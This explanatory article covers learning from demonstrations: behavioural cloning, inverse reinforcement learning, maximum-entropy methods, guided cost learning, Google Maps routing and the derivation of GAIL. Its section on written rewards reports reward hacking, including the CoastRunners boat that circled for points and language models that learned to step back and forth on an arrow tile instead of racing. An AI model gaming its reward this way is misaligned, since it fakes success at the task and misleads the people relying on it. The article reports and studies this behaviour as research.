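# Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation: learning from demonstrations instead of hand-written rewards

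## What problem do demonstrations solve, and what are the ways to learn from them?

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to perform a task from demonstrations, which are recorded examples of someone or something performing it. A demonstration can be a log of a driver's steering, the motion of a robot arm that a person controls remotely, or an expert's written answer to a question. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) lists robotics, driving, video games, medical treatment and text generation among the uses. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, where the system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that somebody has to supply first.

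Learning from demonstrations is older than modern deep learning. In the late 1980s, the ALVINN project at Carnegie Mellon University trained a neural network to turn camera images directly into steering commands by mimicking human driving. According to *Imitation Learning* (Zheng, Verma and colleagues, 2022), Stuart Russell formally defined inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998. IRL methods infer a reward that would explain the demonstrations. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) then combined imitation with a technique for generating images. The resulting method, GAIL, started the line of work on adversarial imitation.

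### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a living room and reach the door. The state $s$ consists of the robot's position and heading and the location of the furniture at one moment. An action $a$ is a command such as "turn left" or "roll forward". The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the next state $s'$. For example, a command to roll ten centimetres nearly always moves the robot ten centimetres on carpet, but on wet tiles the wheels sometimes slip.

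A reward $r(s,a)$ is a number that scores a state or an action. Some authors work with a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. A complete run of states and actions is a trajectory, and its return is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1.$$

Suppose the robot earns 1 for reaching the door and 0 at every other moment, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Arriving at step 50 gives a return of about 0.61, and arriving at step 100 gives about 0.37, so the quicker route scores higher. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Its mathematical model, a Markov decision process, consists of the states, actions, dynamics, reward, discount factor and starting conditions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present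 state and action.

The same terms apply to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the text so far as the state and the next token (a word or part of one) as the action. The dynamics are trivial because each new token is added to the end of the text. The reward still has to be specified. A program can check the answers to many mathematics and coding problems, but there is no comparable rule for distinguishing helpful replies from unhelpful ones.

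### Where a written reward goes wrong

A reward of 1 for reaching the door states the robot's task correctly but is hard to learn from. A robot that moves at random may take a long time to get there, and until it does, every attempt scores zero. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe the usual response, in which experts replace the sparse reward with a denser one that they find by ad hoc trial and error. For example, a programmer might award a point for every step towards the door. But then the robot can collect points forever by repeatedly stepping forward and back, unless the programmer also takes a point off for each step away.

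OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known case of this kind, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent circled in an isolated lagoon, timing its passes to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

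Researchers call this reward hacking, and it still occurs in systems newer than those of 2016. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on a boat race played on a small text grid. Arrow tiles gave a visible reward for moving in the intended direction, while a hidden score measured true performance. Trained on the visible reward, the models learned to step back and forth on a single arrow tile. For the two largest models, the visible reward levelled off at about +22 while the hidden score ended near 0, against a maximum of about +50 for completing laps. The same models had shown no such gap before training.

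The two boat races went wrong for different reasons. In CoastRunners, the written reward was at fault because the boat could score more in the lagoon than by racing properly. On the grid, laps would also have earned more of the visible reward, but the models never tried one because they found the shortcut immediately and training reinforced it. A better reward formula alone would not fix that. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, did complete laps, with no description of the goal and no training on the grid. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of language-model agents that use software tools, also found differences between models, with exploit rates ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

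The remedies OpenAI proposed in 2016 included demonstrations and human feedback. Nearly all players of a racing game try to finish the race, so an agent that imitates them would too. A little human evaluation might also have stopped the circling.

Demonstrations also carry information that people find hard to put into a formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots and other embodied systems, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup. Writing such a formula becomes harder once a robot leaves the factory. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot will then meet combinations of tasks and constraints that nobody can list in advance.

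Besides supplying a missing goal, demonstrations can help a learner reach a goal that is already known. In Go, the goal is clear (win), but random play almost never reaches it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, which gave it a starting point from which reinforcement learning could make progress.

### Four sources of a training signal

A learner with a hand-written reward needs no examples, but it has to practise in an environment, often for thousands or millions of steps. The result depends on how well the reward captures the task.

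Behavioural cloning treats demonstrations as a set of worked exercises. For each recorded state, the demonstrator's action is the right answer, and ordinary supervised learning adjusts the policy to make those answers as probable as possible:

$$\pi_{\text{BC}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big].$$

No reward appears in the formula, and the learner never has to act while it trains. Supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model to reproduce good answers token by token, is the same procedure. This simple method can still work well. *Physical AI* notes that offline human demonstrations have solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. But cloning yields a policy without explaining what the policy is for. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on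 how people choose routes and activities, considers cloning suitable for predicting a traveller's next move under familiar conditions. It advises against using cloning for welfare analysis, which requires a reward to estimate how much better or worse off a change would leave people.

A learner that can practise as well as read the demonstrations can compare the trajectories its own policy produces with the demonstrated ones. Classical IRL and GAIL both work in this setting. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast direct imitation, which learns "how" an expert solves a task, with IRL, which learns "why" the expert behaves that way. Someone who has worked out why the demonstrator walked around the rug can plan a path through a differently furnished room, where copying the old turns would be useless. However, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning the Preferences of a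 Learning Agent* that IRL assumes the human is approximately optimal, which is a poor description of a person who is still learning the task. IRL can also take a lot of computation, because many IRL algorithms repeatedly solve a reinforcement-learning problem while searching for a reward. Ho and Ermon designed GAIL to avoid this by learning a policy directly.

Preference learning requires less of people, who only have to say which of two behaviours is better. The method then fits a reward that scores the preferred behaviour higher. Many people who could not write a good answer to a difficult question can still pick the better of two, and Sun and van der Schaar say this is the practical reason comparisons became a core part of training chat models. Comparisons can also let a model outperform the demonstrator, which pure copying generally does not.

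| Source of the signal | Data it needs | Must the learner practise in the environment? | Does a reusable reward come out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reward | None, but a programmer must write the reward | Yes | The reward exists before training starts |
| Behavioural cloning | Demonstrations with states and actions | No | No |
| Demonstrations with practice (IRL, GAIL) | Demonstrations | Yes in the original methods; some later ones use recorded data alone | Yes from IRL; generally not from GAIL |
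| Comparisons (preference learning) | Judgments of which of two behaviours is better | Usually; for a language model, practice means writing answers | Yes, unless the method trains the policy directly on the comparisons |

The distinctions in the table are less strict than they look, especially in the column on practice. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list five IRL methods. The one from 2016 trains by interacting with the environment, while the four from 2022 onwards work from fixed data. Adversarial methods have changed less, with six of the seven on the same list still needing interaction.

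### Three kinds of distribution shift

A system trained from any of the four sources can do well in training and badly afterwards. "Distribution shift" means that the situations a system meets later differ from those in its training data, and it takes three forms here.

Covariate shift occurs when the learner meets states distributed differently from those in its training data. For example, a small steering error can take a robot trained by behavioural cloning up against a sofa that no demonstrator approached. Dynamics shift occurs when the environment responds to actions differently at deployment than in training, as when a living room's carpet is replaced with polished wood. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the learned reward rises while true quality falls, because the policy has moved outside the data used to learn the reward. For example, a language model can earn high scores for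 incoherent text.

### Generative adversarial networks

Adversarial imitation borrows its machinery from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two neural networks against each other. The generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image $x$ and outputs the probability that it came from a collection of real images and not from the generator. The inventors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, each side improving under pressure from the other. In mathematical form the two networks play a game over a single quantity, which the discriminator's training pushes up and the generator's training pushes down:

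$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator, with one update of each in the original experiments. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ and $p_G(x)$ are the probabilities of the image $x$ under the real data and the generator. If the generator matches the data exactly, this fraction is one half for every image, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the game's only solution. They also proved that training reaches it if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator is optimal at every step.

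Real networks meet neither condition, and the 2014 paper describes two ways training can go wrong. Early in training, the artificial images are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The term $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is then almost flat and gives the generator little indication of how to improve. The paper therefore has the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger early signal. The generator may also collapse if it trains for too long against an outdated discriminator, producing nearly the same image from many different noise inputs.

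Image generation has since moved largely to other methods. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) reports that many modern text-to-image systems use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from an image. Adversarial training found a new use in imitation learning when Ho and Ermon replaced the images with state-action pairs and used the discriminator's output as the reward. Once imitation is perfect, the discriminator can only guess, so it outputs one half everywhere and no longer ranks any action above another. Perfect imitation therefore produces a policy but no useful reward, which explains the entry for GAIL in the table.

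## How is a reward inferred from behaviour?

GAIL took much of its mathematics from earlier IRL methods. The problem those methods address is ill-posed, because even perfect knowledge of the best behaviour does not determine the reward. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch traced this observation to Russell's *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998).

### The condition for a policy to be optimal

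Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Suppose there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the demonstrator always takes action $a_1$. The last assumption loses no generality, because in each state we can label the demonstrator's chosen action $a_1$. Let $R$ be the list of rewards, one per state, and let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to every state.

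The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards. It equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, so $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. Solving for $V$ gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. The demonstrator's policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states. In symbols, $P_{a_1} V$ must be at least as large as $P_a V$ in every state, which gives the condition

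$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

In a world with two rooms, one action leads to room A and the other to room B, whichever room the robot is in. The demonstrator always chooses B. The condition then reduces to $R(B) \ge R(A)$. Rewards of 0 for A and 1 for B satisfy it, as do 0 and 100, or −5 and −4.

A reward $R$ that is the same in every state, such as zero everywhere, is consistent with any demonstrations because it makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. So a method that only looks for a consistent reward may return one that contains no information about the task.

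Ng and Russell therefore added criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) describes two. The first favours rewards under which the demonstrator's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, with reward size capped so that the margin cannot grow without limit. The second favours small rewards, and in practice it leaves most states with a reward of zero. Both fit into a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Ng and Russell called the criteria heuristics, and the demonstrations give no evidence for either. A demonstrator may care a little about many things, and the second criterion would still favour a reward based on only one or two.

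### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way for a learner to perform as well as the demonstrator without identifying the reward. They assumed the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. For a car, the features $\phi(s)$ might record which lane it is in and whether it has just hit something. The learner does not know the weights $w$, which determine how much each feature matters.

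The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big].$$

Because the reward is linear in the features, the expected return of the policy is simply $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. Suppose the learner finds a policy whose feature expectations lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$. If the weight vector has length at most 1, the difference in return satisfies

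$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

The bound holds for every such $w$, so it holds for the true one, whatever that is. A driver who matches the expert's time in each lane and number of collisions will score the same as the expert under any weighting of lanes and collisions.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It then finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin. It uses those weights as the reward, runs reinforcement learning to get the best policy for them, adds that policy to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin above $\varepsilon$. A mixture that picks one of the collected policies at random at the start of each run then comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng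 stress that the weights the algorithm finds need not be the expert's.

They also proved how many demonstrations are enough. With 10 features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1 on returns of at most 10, their formula gives about 12,000 trajectories for 95% confidence. In practice far fewer sufficed. In a highway simulator with 15 features, one of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced each style from its one recording. The learned reward gave collisions a negative weight for the "nice" style, which avoided them, and a large positive weight for the "nasty" style, which hit as many cars as possible. This evidence is qualitative, because there was no true reward to score the results against and the researchers picked the final policies by inspection.

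A second test, on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, did have a known reward. The method came close to the expert's performance after a few trajectories, while a program that copied the expert's action in cells that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere needed many more.

The guarantee depends on the list of features. Suppose the living-room robot's features record contact with furniture and arrival at the door, but the demonstrator was also avoiding a newly cleaned rug. A route across the rug has the same feature expectations as the demonstrated route around it, so the algorithm does not favour either. Abbeel and Ng showed that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest reward that the features miss in any one state. They call this graceful degradation, but the loss can recur at every step, so with a discount factor of 0.99, a missing term of size $e$ can reduce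 the return by up to $200e$.

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated feature matching as a zero-sum game. One player picks the reward weights that make the learner do worst relative to the expert, and the other picks a policy to do as well as possible under those weights. If the learner knows in advance which features are good and which are bad, the resulting policy can outperform the expert.

### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

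Feature matching has its own ambiguity, because many policies and mixtures of policies can have the same feature expectations. Real demonstrators are also inconsistent. A taxi driver may take the best route on most days and a slightly worse one on others, and no informative reward makes both optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by modelling the demonstrator as choosing trajectories at random, with better ones more likely.

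Let $f(\tau)$ be the feature counts of a trajectory $\tau$, meaning the sum of $\phi(s)$ over the states it visits, and let $f_E$ be the average counts in the demonstrations. (Ziebart and colleagues do not discount.) Many probability distributions over trajectories have average counts equal to $f_E$. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that is otherwise as spread out as possible, so that the model expresses no preference that the features do not require. Formally, it maximises the entropy $-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau)$ subject to $\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) = f_E$ and $\sum_\tau P(\tau) = 1$. We attach a multiplier $w$ to the first constraint and $\lambda$ to the second, and set the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero:

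$$-\log P(\tau) - 1 + w \cdot f(\tau) - \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$P(\tau) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot f(\tau))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(w \cdot f(\tau')).$$

The multipliers $w$ are the reward weights, and $w \cdot f(\tau)$ is the return of the trajectory. So the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return. The partition function $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

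Suppose the living-room robot has three routes to the door, with returns of 3, 1 and 1. The exponentials of these returns are 20.1, 2.7 and 2.7, which add up to 25.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives a probability of 0.79 that the demonstrator takes the first route and 0.11 for each of the others. Since the model gives the other routes some probability, an occasional detour no longer contradicts the reward.

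We can now test the zero reward against the demonstrations. With all returns equal to zero, each route has probability one third, which fits badly if the demonstrator takes the first route four times out of five. Larger differences in reward now also describe a more consistent demonstrator, since halving the returns to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5 lowers the probability of the best route to 0.58.

The demonstrations still don't fully determine the reward, because adding 10 to all three returns leaves the probabilities unchanged, as do certain other adjustments known as reward shaping. For a closely related model, Cao and colleagues showed that this ambiguity can be resolved with demonstrations for the same reward under two different discount factors, or in environments that differ enough.

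To fit the weights, the method maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrations, $L(w) = w \cdot f_E - \log Z$. Differentiating $\log Z$ gives the feature counts that the model itself expects, so

$$\nabla L(w) = f_E - \sum_\tau P(\tau)\, f(\tau).$$

The gradient is the expert's feature counts minus the model's. If a feature appears more often in the expert's behaviour than the model predicts, its weight goes up. In the example, suppose one feature marks the first route and the expert took that route in 90% of runs. The expert's count is 0.90 and the model's is 0.79, so the weight rises. It stops rising when the two counts are equal, which happens when the first route's return exceeds the others by 2.89 instead of 2. If the expert had taken the first route every time, the weight would grow without limit, and the method would need a penalty on large weights to keep it finite.

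At the maximum, the model's feature counts equal the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also applies. But the model treats the demonstrator's mistakes as random noise, so it infers the wrong reward when those mistakes are systematic.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, recorded over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. For each of 7,403 held-out trips, they compared the model's most likely route with the one the driver took. The two routes matched over at least 90% of the distance in 53.0% of trips, compared with 43.1% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

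The closest competing method, at 50.8%, modelled each turn separately instead of whole routes. This can distort the probabilities. Suppose three routes are equally good, and two of them share their first road. A model of whole routes gives each a probability of one third, but a model of separate turns splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the third route gets one half and the two that share a road get a quarter each.

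### Random environments

The formula for $P(\tau)$ assumes that an action always has the same result. When results are random, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's weight by the probability of the random events along it. Ziebart and colleagues presented this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour. In other cases it can be badly wrong, because it treats a lucky outcome as partly the demonstrator's choice.

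Suppose a safe action always gives a return of 1, while a gamble gives 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. The gamble's average return is only 0.3, but its weight in the approximation is $0.1e^3 + 0.9e^0 = 2.91$, compared with $e^1 = 2.72$ for the safe action. The model therefore predicts that the demonstrator gambles 52% of the time. If the demonstrator mostly plays safe, fitting the model will change the reward to account for this caution, even though the safe action already has the higher average return.

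Maximum causal entropy removes the error. It maximises only the randomness of the demonstrator's choices, given what the demonstrator knew when making each one, and leaves the randomness of the environment alone. Zeng (2025), in *Aligning Human and AI Systems*, gives the resulting policy in recursive form:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} \exp Q(s',a')\Big].$$

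This formulation averages over next states before taking the exponential, so it values a gamble at its average. In the example, the weights become $e^{0.3} = 1.35$ and $e^1 = 2.72$, and the predicted chance of gambling falls to 33%. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called this formulation of IRL the most popular at the time.

### The cost of the inner loop

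Each gradient step needs the feature counts that the model expects under the current reward. To get them, the learner has to work out how the demonstrator would behave if that reward were the true one, which is itself a reinforcement-learning problem. Ziebart and colleagues could solve it exactly on a road map by working backwards from the destination to get the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits to each road. Both passes need a full table of states and known dynamics. A robot arm has continuous joint angles and touches objects whose weight and friction nobody has measured, so solving the problem even once takes a long time, and IRL may need to solve it hundreds of times.

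Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, avoided the full solution by sampling. They worked with a cost $c_\theta(\tau)$, the negative of the return, which a neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes from the robot's state. The hard part of the likelihood is the partition function, which they estimated from $M$ trajectories drawn from some distribution $q$:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(-c_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

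Dividing by $q(\tau_j)$ corrects for $q$ producing some trajectories more often than others. The accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on $q$. In the three-route example, $Z$ is 25.5. If $q$ is uniform, a single sample gives an estimate of either 60.3 or 8.2, which is right only on average. If $q$ matches the model's own probabilities of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, every sample gives exactly 25.5. The best sampler is therefore a policy that already produces trajectories with the probabilities the model assigns them under the current cost.

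That policy isn't available at the start, so the algorithm improves the policy and the cost together. The robot runs its current policy a few times, and the algorithm adds these trajectories to its pool of samples and uses the pool to update the cost. It then improves the policy a little under the new cost, with a limit on how much the policy can change, and the cycle repeats. Guided cost learning thus updates the cost within a single run of policy learning, whereas earlier methods solved for a policy within every cost update.

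Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on a PR2, a two-armed research robot. For each of two tasks, people guided the robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations. The first task was to place a plate gently in a dish rack. A hand-written cost function had made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. Guided cost learning succeeded in 100% of trials, and an earlier method that did not adapt its sampler succeeded in none. The second task was to pour almonds from one cup into another, which the robot had to find with its camera. Guided cost learning succeeded in 84.7% of these trials, and the earlier method in 10%. With a simpler cost function in place of the neural network, guided cost learning never succeeded at pouring.

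Despite these figures, the learned costs were not always reusable. When Finn and colleagues kept the pouring cost fixed and trained a new policy on it from scratch, success fell to 34%, though the same test on the plate task still gave 100%. They concluded that for complex skills the cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and that one can keep the policy and discard the cost. Discarding the cost gives up much of the advantage IRL was supposed to have over copying.

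Zeng later described an alternating algorithm that takes one policy step and one reward step per round, and proved that its average error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds. The proof also covers rewards that are not linear in the features, but for those it guarantees convergence only to a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best reward.

### Routes in Google Maps

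Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google describe the largest published use of IRL in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which addresses the same problem as the Pittsburgh taxi work. Their road network has about 200 million states, and they trained on 110 million routes that users had driven. The largest reward model has 360 million parameters. Training the worldwide version took 1.4 GPU-years, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 1.4 years.

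A learned reward suits this task better than a learned policy. The best turn at each place depends on the destination, so a policy would have to cover every combination of place and destination. The reward of a road segment is the same for every destination, so Google can compute the rewards once, store them and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

To reduce the computation in the inner loop, the researchers split the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. They also changed the model of the traveller so that it chooses randomly only for the first few steps, favouring better routes as in maximum-entropy IRL. After that it follows the single best route, which takes much less computation. Ten random steps gave the most accurate routes in their tests, and training ran 70% faster than with maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers suggest that people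 may plan in a similar way, weighing nearby options carefully and approximating the rest.

A predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driven route exactly. The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, IRL raised the share of correct routes from about 43% to about 50%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, tested only in nine metropolitan areas, the relative gain was 24.1%.

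Very little of this improvement came from the new model of the traveller. It gained 0.4% for driving and 0.2% for two-wheelers over the next-best IRL method with the same kind of reward. The form of the reward mattered more. In the nine areas, the baseline matched 42.7% of driving routes, while the new method matched 45.5% with a simple linear reward and 49.3% once every road segment had its own adjustable reward. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and the model learned from drivers to send people through it. Such a correction is valuable, but it applies only to that road and would not help on a new road that nobody has driven.

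Barnes and colleagues warn that the model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what travellers want, even after they filtered out poor routes. The source of the data may add to this problem, because the trips come from people navigating with Google Maps, and some of them presumably followed routes it had suggested.

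## How does generative adversarial imitation learning work?

Guided cost learning had to fit a cost function even for tasks where only the policy was needed. Ho and Ermon asked why a learner should infer a cost if the goal is to act like the demonstrator. Many researchers already judge an IRL algorithm by the policy it leads to. Ho and Ermon therefore worked out which policy would result from running IRL and then reinforcement learning, and looked for a way to learn that policy directly. They used costs instead of rewards, so lower numbers are better.

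### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure of a policy records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Suppose a robot starts in room A and at each step chooses whether to be in room A or room B next. It chooses B 80% of the time, whichever room it is in. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step has a weight of 1 and all later steps have a combined weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The robot spends the first step in A and each later step in A with probability 0.2, so its discounted number of visits to A is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. It chooses B on 80% of those visits, so the occupancy measure is 2.24 for going from A to B and 0.56 for staying in A.

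The expected total cost of a policy is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$ over all states and actions. If each step in A costs 1 and each step in B costs 0, the robot's expected total cost is 2.8.

We can also recover the policy from the occupancy measure. Dividing 2.24 by 2.8 gives back the 80%, and in general $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$. Syed, Bowling and Schapire showed in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) that no other policy has the same occupancy measure, except for policies that differ only in states they never reach, where the formula divides zero by zero. A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure therefore behaves exactly like the expert.

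Not every table of numbers is a valid occupancy measure, because the robot can only be in a room where it started or to which it has moved. With $p_0(s)$ as the probability of starting in state $s$, this requirement is

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a').$$

For room A, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × (0.56 + 1.44) = 2.8, as required. The requirement is linear in $\rho$, so the average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. The set of occupancy measures is therefore convex, which the main proof depends on.

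### Inverse reinforcement learning as a matching problem

Ho and Ermon began with maximum causal entropy IRL, but they allowed the cost to be any function of the state and action instead of a weighted sum of chosen features. Such a flexible cost can overfit a small set of demonstrations, so they added a penalty $\psi(c)$, called a regulariser. IRL then looks for the cost

$$\tilde{c} = \arg\max_c \; -\psi(c) + \Big(\min_\pi -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)].$$

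Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]$ is the expected discounted total cost of policy $\pi$, and $H(\pi)$ is its causal entropy, which measures how random its choices are. The search favours cost functions that give the expert a low cost and every other policy a high one. Reinforcement learning on $\tilde{c}$ then finds the policy that minimises $-H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde{c}(s,a)]$.

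The central result of the 2016 paper is that these two stages together produce the policy

$$\arg\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E), \qquad \text{where } \psi^*(x) = \max_c \Big(\sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c)\Big).$$

The function $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$. It measures how much the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's under the cost function least favourable to the learner, minus the penalty $\psi$ assigns to that function. So IRL followed by reinforcement learning yields a fairly random policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's, and the choice of $\psi$ determines what "close" means.

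The proof depends on exchanging the order of two steps. Both stages optimise the same expression,

$$-H(\rho) + \sum_{s,a} \big(\rho(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c),$$

which IRL maximises over costs and reinforcement learning minimises over occupancy measures. The expression is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $c$, and in that case a minimax theorem guarantees the same solution in either order. We can therefore hold the policy fixed and maximise over costs first, which turns the last two terms into $\psi^*(\rho - \rho_E)$. The cost function has then disappeared from the problem, and only a search over policies remains.

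This makes IRL the dual of a matching problem. A constrained optimisation problem often has a dual, which replaces each constraint with a weighted penalty for breaking it and searches for the right weights. If $\psi$ is constant, the original problem is to find the most random policy that satisfies $\rho(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)$ for every state and action, and the costs $c(s,a)$ are the weights in its dual.

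Classical IRL raises the cost of any state-action pair that the learner visits more often than the expert and lowers the cost of any pair that it visits less often. After each adjustment, it solves for the best policy again, and this inner loop takes a lot of computation.

### Three choices of regulariser

With a constant regulariser, the learner's occupancy measure exactly equals the expert's. This is ideal if the expert's occupancy measure is known, but a learner has only a finite set of recordings. A walking robot almost never returns to precisely the same joint angles, so nearly all state-action pairs are missing from the data, and exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting them. It would also impose a separate constraint for every pair, which is far too many for a large environment.

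A second choice sets $\psi$ to zero for weighted sums of known features and to infinity for all other costs. If the weight vector has length at most 1, $\psi^*$ is the distance between the feature expectations of learner and expert, which Abbeel and Ng's method reduces. If the weights are instead non-negative and add up to 1, $\psi^*$ is the learner's excess cost on its worst feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game. Ho, Ermon and a colleague had already used both versions to train large neural-network policies in environments with hundreds of observed variables. Both versions depend on someone choosing the right features.

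For GAIL, Ho and Ermon designed a regulariser that permits any cost function as long as the cost is negative everywhere:

$$\psi_{\text{GA}}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[g(c(s,a))\big], \qquad g(x) = -x - \log(1 - e^x) \;\text{ for } x < 0.$$

The penalty $g$ is smallest at a cost of −0.69, where it equals 1.39. It rises to 2.45 at −0.1 and 4.62 at −0.01, and grows without limit as the cost approaches zero. A cost function therefore incurs a large penalty if it assigns high costs to the expert's behaviour. The penalty is averaged over the expert's behaviour, so it also adapts to the available demonstrations.

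The formula for $g$ looks arbitrary, but it simplifies when we work out the conjugate. For a single state-action pair, we have to maximise $(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)\,c - \rho_E\, g(c)$. Substituting the formula for $g$ cancels the term $\rho_E\, c$ and leaves $\rho_\pi\, c + \rho_E \log(1 - e^c)$. If we now write the cost as $c = \log D$, with $D$ between 0 and 1, and add up over all pairs, we get

$$\psi_{\text{GA}}^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) = \max_D \; \sum_{s,a} \Big[\rho_\pi \log D + \rho_E \log(1 - D)\Big].$$

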